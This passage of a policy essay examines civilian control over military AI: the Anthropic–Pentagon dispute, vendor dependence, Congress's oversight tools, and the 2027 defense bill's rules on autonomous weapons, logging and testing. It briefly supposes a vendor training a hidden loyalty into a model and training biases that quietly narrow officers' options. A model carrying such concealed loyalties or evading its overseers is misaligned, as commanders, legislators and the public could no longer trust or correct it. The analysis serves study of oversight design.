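Withdrawing is harder for a model vendor than for a mercenary captain, who can take his men home overnight, because copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems keep running whether or not Anthropic approves. In this case the government ended the relationship, but it still needed its supplier, since Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months. If a vendor withdrew, the military would lose new versions and repairs, and would feel the loss gradually as its enemies' models improved. A model that runs on the vendor's own computers is closer to Starlink, because the vendor could cut off access at once.

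An AI vendor could not do what Wagner did, because it has no fighters and commands no units. A hostile vendor could, however, hide a secret loyalty in the next version of its model during training, though Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. A vendor could also influence the military without meaning to. If training made a model slightly less likely to propose strikes near villages, every headquarters that used it would see fewer such options, and officers might not realize that any were missing. Human staff officers also choose which options reach the president, but they do not all have the same biases.

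Machiavelli distrusted mercenaries because they served for money, so an enemy could offer them more. Anthropic, by contrast, put a $200 million agreement at risk, and it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A supplier that acts on principle is harder for an enemy to bribe, but also harder for its own government to win over. Its principles may also change when the company gets new leaders or owners.

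A model is harder to judge than a mercenary captain, whom a ruler could judge by whether he won. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version of Claude before using it, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. But Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Even the developer cannot fully explain how it works inside. The Pentagon has replaced Claude with another black box, though it may trust the new owner more.

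By Avant's tests, Claude gave the military good functional control, and Hegseth told Amodei that it had "exquisite capabilities". Hegseth gave up some of that functional control to strengthen political control. Both sides claimed social control, Anthropic by appealing to democratic values and Hegseth by contrasting American principles with "Silicon Valley ideology". The public had no direct say in either the contract or the model's training.

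### Building, replacing or binding the supplier

A government that wants to depend less on vendors could build its own models in a state-owned laboratory. The United States made many of its own rifles at the Springfield Armory until 1968, and it still owns the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, although contractors run them. A state-owned AI laboratory would need enormous computing power and would have to compete with private companies for a small number of researchers. The government might therefore have to accept worse models in exchange for less dependence on vendors, which is the trade-off Kruck and Johansen describe.

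Public ownership would also give the executive control over the training. A president could have the model retrained with no outside company able to refuse or object. Political control over the supplier would improve, but the public could lose a check on the president.

Keeping several suppliers ready would preserve more of the private companies' skill. The Pentagon would have to run its planning software on at least two models at all times and test how quickly units could switch, since taking six months to switch would be too long in a war. The suppliers would also have to be free to refuse the secretary's demands. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept those demands or risk the same label. If every vendor gives in for fear of that label, the military may lose their candid warnings about what their models cannot do.

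Better contract terms could settle part of the dispute more easily. A vendor could give the Pentagon a fixed version of its model to keep for several years, with no remote access for the vendor, and disclose every failure it knows of. It could also list the uses for which it does not vouch for the model. The Pentagon could still use the model in those ways, but a named official would have to accept the risk in writing. This resembles Cohen's unequal dialogue, in which the expert can object but the civilian decides. It would work for Anthropic's concern about autonomous weapons if the company were willing to let the Pentagon overrule it.

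It would not address the concern about surveillance, which would remain even if the model worked perfectly. The "any lawful use" clause leaves the limits on surveillance to whoever writes and interprets the law. The executive's lawyers interpret it first, often in secret, and a court may never hear of the program. Only Congress could set a limit that binds every vendor and the president.

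## Congress, the president and the 2027 defense bill

Congress can set limits for the president because the US Constitution gives the president command of the armed forces but gives Congress the power to fund them and make rules for them. The military therefore has divided principals, meaning two civilian authorities that direct the same agent and may want different things from it.

Most theories of civilian control treat "the civilians" as one party. When there are two, such as Congress and the president, the military can play one against the other, but each can also learn from the military what the other is hiding. In 2026 a Senate committee wrote rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into the annual defense authorization bill, which makes the bill a good test of how these relationships change when machines carry out military orders.

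### Why one army adapted and the other did not

Deborah Avant studied divided control in *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994) by comparing how the British and American armies handled guerrilla wars. The British army started badly in South Africa in 1899 and in Malaya in 1948, but adapted both times. In Malaya it replaced large sweeps with small patrols and worked closely with the police. The US Army mostly fought in Vietnam the way it had prepared to fight the Soviet Union in Europe.

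Avant's explanation is institutional. A British cabinet normally controls a majority in Parliament, so officers answered to one set of civilians and had good reason to anticipate what those civilians wanted. In Washington, the president and Congress each worried about what the other would gain from closer supervision, so they left the army freer to decide whom to promote and what to train for. When President John F. Kennedy pressed the army to prepare for guerrilla wars, its leaders added courses but kept rewarding skill in large conventional battles. They risked little because Congress was content with the army as it was. In Feaver's model, this kind of division among civilians lowers the penalty an officer expects for not doing what they want.

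There are other explanations. John Nagl, an army officer who compared the same two armies in Malaya and Vietnam, gave more weight to their cultures. Malaya was also an easier war, since the guerrillas came mostly from an ethnic minority and got little help from abroad. The US Marines answered to the same president and Congress as the army, but they put small teams in Vietnamese villages to live alongside local militia. Institutions probably mattered, but three wars are too few to say how much.

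### The plane that Congress kept

The dispute over the A-10, an attack plane from the 1970s that supports troops on the ground, shows both effects of divided control. Air Force leaders have tried for more than a decade to retire it and spend the money on newer aircraft, but Congress has repeatedly stopped them. For fiscal 2026, the Air Force asked to retire all 162 remaining A-10s, and Congress made it keep at least 103 through September 2026.

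Air Force officers who liked the A-10 had an ally in Congress and gave it information about the plane. In 2015 Major General James Post told a room of officers that anyone who gave Congress information about the A-10's capabilities was committing treason. The Air Force reprimanded Post and removed him from his job. His threat would have been pointless if official briefings had given Congress the same information.

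The Air Force may still have been right about the A-10. Some of the plane's defenders in Congress represented states with A-10 bases, and keeping old aircraft leaves less money for new ones. But Congress, like the president, has the right to make wrong decisions. The Senate's 2027 bill has sections on the inventories of fighters, radar planes and transports, according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

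### What Congress needs officers for

Congress has four main means of controlling the military, and they depend on human officers to different degrees.

| Means | How Congress uses it | Does it need a human officer? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Sets amounts and attaches conditions | No, though the pressure falls on people who want pay, programs or travel |
| Statute | Requires or forbids particular acts | Not to pass it, but somebody has to notice and report a breach |
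| Confirmation | The Senate approves promotions and senior posts | Yes |
| Hearings and testimony | Members question people who know what happened | Yes, or another human witness |

Confirmation also makes testimony more useful, because the Senate Armed Services Committee asks nominees for senior posts to promise to give their personal views when asked, even if these differ from the administration's. General Eric Shinseki's estimate of the troops needed in Iraq became public because a senator asked him. American officers also swear to support the Constitution, and their oath, unlike that of enlisted soldiers, does not mention obeying the president.

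An AI staff does not need Senate confirmation or take an oath, and it reports to whoever configures it. In the United States that would normally be the executive branch, perhaps through a vendor. A congressional committee could question a copy of the model, but the Pentagon could have instructed that copy not to discuss certain subjects. Military officers receive such instructions too, but some discuss those subjects anyway.

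The Senate bill shows how much Congress still relies on officers. It would make the Pentagon tell Congress when it delays an officer's promotion, and when certain generals and admirals lose their posts or leave early. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) connects both chambers' bills to lawmakers' efforts to check the Pentagon, after a year in which some lawmakers accused it of firing military leaders for political reasons. Retraining an AI model that gives unwelcome answers could have the same effect as firing a general, so Congress might want similar notice when the Pentagon does it.

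### A directive that the executive can rewrite

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. It requires that the people in charge of such a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. It does not require anyone to steer the weapon or approve each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an example from Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, in which a person assesses the situation and deploys a weapon that then operates autonomously.

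Under the directive, senior officials review such weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

All of this is executive policy, so the executive can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress has responded with three laws that keep it informed of decisions after they are made. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, notify it within 30 days of granting a waiver, and report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

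On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The same memorandum told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly. The order required only Trump's signature. If Congress passed a law to reverse a change to the directive and the president vetoed it, an override would take 290 of 435 votes in the House and 67 of 100 in the Senate, assuming every member voted.

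### What the Senate committee wrote

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would put the review process into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes most of its requirements:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it, and take manual control if it fails.
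- Systems must keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets.
- The Pentagon's operational testing office must check that systems work in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- A central repository must collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Surveillance was one of the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Other Democratic senators had proposed more specific protections.

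Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, sponsored the amendment on ultimate human responsibility. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the amendment would effectively override Trump's memorandum by keeping people involved in decisions to kill. The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion price and Trump's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran.

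The committee's Republican majority accepted this language, so it had support beyond the minority party. But parts of it are weak. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office by two-thirds. Related bills also contain some loose wording. S. 4682, a Senate bill, would let operators supervise a weapon and halt its use of force only "when appropriate given system design", a condition that a designer could meet by building a weapon that nobody can supervise.

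The Senate Armed Services Committee still supports the adoption of AI. Its summary of the bill lists a Pentagon-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed" and permission to create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. It also lists a study of whether AI is eroding the skills of the people who use it.

### The House version and the bill in December

The House text would leave more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility for the use of force" and include procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorize, supervise and end that use of force.

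For an AI-operated force, each version has an advantage. The Senate's standards would be harder for a president to change because they would be law, although Basumallik and colleagues note that the text leaves unclear whether waivers would survive. The House's wording is more specific about who must be responsible. A president who personally commanded thousands of machines could claim to hold "ultimate human responsibility" for all of them, but could less easily claim that this preserved commanders' existing responsibility.

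Neither version was law in early December. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the Iran war, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) adds that House Republicans arranged to attach a voter identification bill, which had already stalled in the Senate, before sending the defense bill there. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that in November Democrats were pushing to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel. On December 3, lawmakers were still seeking to add restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

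The AI rules could therefore still change or disappear, even though none of these disputes is mainly about them. This is a drawback of legislating through a bill that also covers subjects as different as submarines and dental care.

### When a person approves the wrong target

Witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is a problem for any law that relies on human judgment, because a person can approve a target without having time to check it.

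The missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows what can go wrong. It killed 175 people, mostly young girls. Some people speculated that Claude had been involved, but Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, blamed the Maven targeting system and the officials behind it much more than Claude. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and Baker argued that nobody had updated the database. If so, an official who checked the target against that database would have found nothing wrong.

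People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases still showed it at its old address. That July the director of the CIA, George Tenet, told a House committee that an intelligence officer had doubted the target before the strike, but the strike went ahead. His testimony suggested a different remedy than bad data alone would have. In an AI-operated force there might be no such officer, and Congress would have to search the system's records for any sign that the target was in doubt.

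### Whether Congress could watch an AI force

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress prefers "fire alarms" to "police patrols". It spends little time searching for problems and relies on the people affected by them to complain. Officers are some of its best sources of warnings about military problems, and without them Congress would have to search for those problems itself.

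Logs would make it easier to check an AI force's strikes, because reviewers could read a random sample. If 1 percent of strikes had a fault that a careful reader could spot in the logs, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one strike in 1,000 had such a fault, the sample would have to be about 3,000, which a few dozen people could read. They would also need outside information, such as recent satellite images, because the log of a strike based on an old database might look normal.

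Evaluators would have to work for Congress. The testing office in the Senate bill belongs to the Pentagon, whose leaders can shrink it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would suit them better, though it would need more AI specialists with high security clearances. Evaluators with their own copy of the model could rerun a decision with one fact changed and check that the Pentagon was using the version they had tested. Kelly's separate *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would help by requiring the Pentagon to publish its testing standards and report to Congress every six months.

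A law from the previous year shows how easily such checks could unintentionally exclude an AI force. It requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some very powerful systems may have fewer. An AI system might fall below the threshold if it replaced most of the officers who would have used it.

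**Conditions on money** can force the executive to hand over records. The 2026 defense law withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon met several conditions, including giving Congress unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. The Senate's 2027 bill contains more limits on officials' travel. These limits work because officials want to travel, so they would still work on the officials who run an AI force.

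Congress's control of funding might constrain an AI force less than a human one. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, and soldiers expect to be paid every month. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the pressure to pay the troops was so great that the administration used billions of dollars from research funds to do it. AI systems would not need wages, and once the government owned the machines and software, it could keep them running for some time on stored fuel, electricity and spare parts.

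Congress could restore the old effect by making each model's authorization expire after two years unless Congress voted to renew it. But if the renewal got stuck in a bill like this year's, the country could lose its defenses over a dispute about voter identification. Congress would need a safer fallback, such as letting a force whose authorization had lapsed defend the country but not start new operations.

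Avant's theory predicts that an agent with two principals will exploit their disagreements. An AI staff with no program or promotion to protect would have less reason to do that, although its vendor might lobby Congress instead. The theory also holds that each principal can learn from the military what the other hides, but this requires a military that will talk to both. If the executive configures the AI, it will be more obedient to the president, and Congress will lose a source of information. Logs and evaluators could make up for much of that loss, but creating them would require a law that the president signs or Congress passes over a veto.

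### The case for a single commander

Some people would welcome the shift toward the president. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that a single executive can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and that voters can more easily tell whom to blame. A legislature of 535 members cannot respond to a missile that will land in ten minutes, and an enemy with a unified command would not wait for Congress to decide. Members may also leak plans or protect local factories, and conflicting instructions from Congress and the president could make it unclear which ones an AI system should follow.

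Avant's comparison supports part of this argument, since the army with united principals adapted better. But much of what Congress wants would not slow a response to an attack. Testing happens before a war, keeping records takes a computer almost no time, and legislators can read the records afterwards. Only rules that require a person to approve or supervise an action cause delays in an emergency, and Congress could write narrow exceptions to them for defense against incoming missiles.

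The British system also had a safeguard that the American system lacks. Parliament can dismiss a government by a simple majority vote, as it did in 1979, while removing a president requires impeachment by the House and a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An AI force that answered only to the president would give the United States the unity of the British system without that safeguard.

### When a statute and an order conflict

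In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorized the navy to stop American ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's administration told captains to stop ships sailing to or from them. Captain George Little followed the order and seized a ship that had left a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court ruled in *Little v. Barreme* that the order did not excuse him for going beyond the statute, and that he owed the owners damages.

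The ruling gave officers a personal reason to read the statute. An AI system cannot pay damages, so its designers would have to decide in advance which instruction it follows. Law-following AI would follow a valid statute, but the president may claim that the statute is unconstitutional. In the steel seizure case of 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress, but he did not say that it disappears.

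The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to end hostilities after about 60 days unless Congress approves them, but presidents have disputed its limits. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration argued that bombing Libya did not count as "hostilities". An AI force that obeyed the statute literally might stop fighting on the 61st day, perhaps with allied troops in danger, while one that always obeyed the president would make the statute useless.

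A reasonable rule would require the AI to refuse an order if a statute plainly forbids the specific act, as the Senate's nuclear provision would, and to tell both branches. If the dispute is about how far the president's powers as commander in chief extend, the AI would keep following orders and report the conflict to Congress, which could then cut off money or go to court. Congress could not count on a quick answer from the courts, which have often declined to rule on war powers.

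Presidents would have an incentive to describe every conflict as a constitutional one. Congress could limit this by listing the forbidden acts in the statute and having its own evaluators test whether the model refuses them. The reports would also have to reach Congress automatically, with no way for the executive to edit them, or the president could decide which conflicts Congress heard about.
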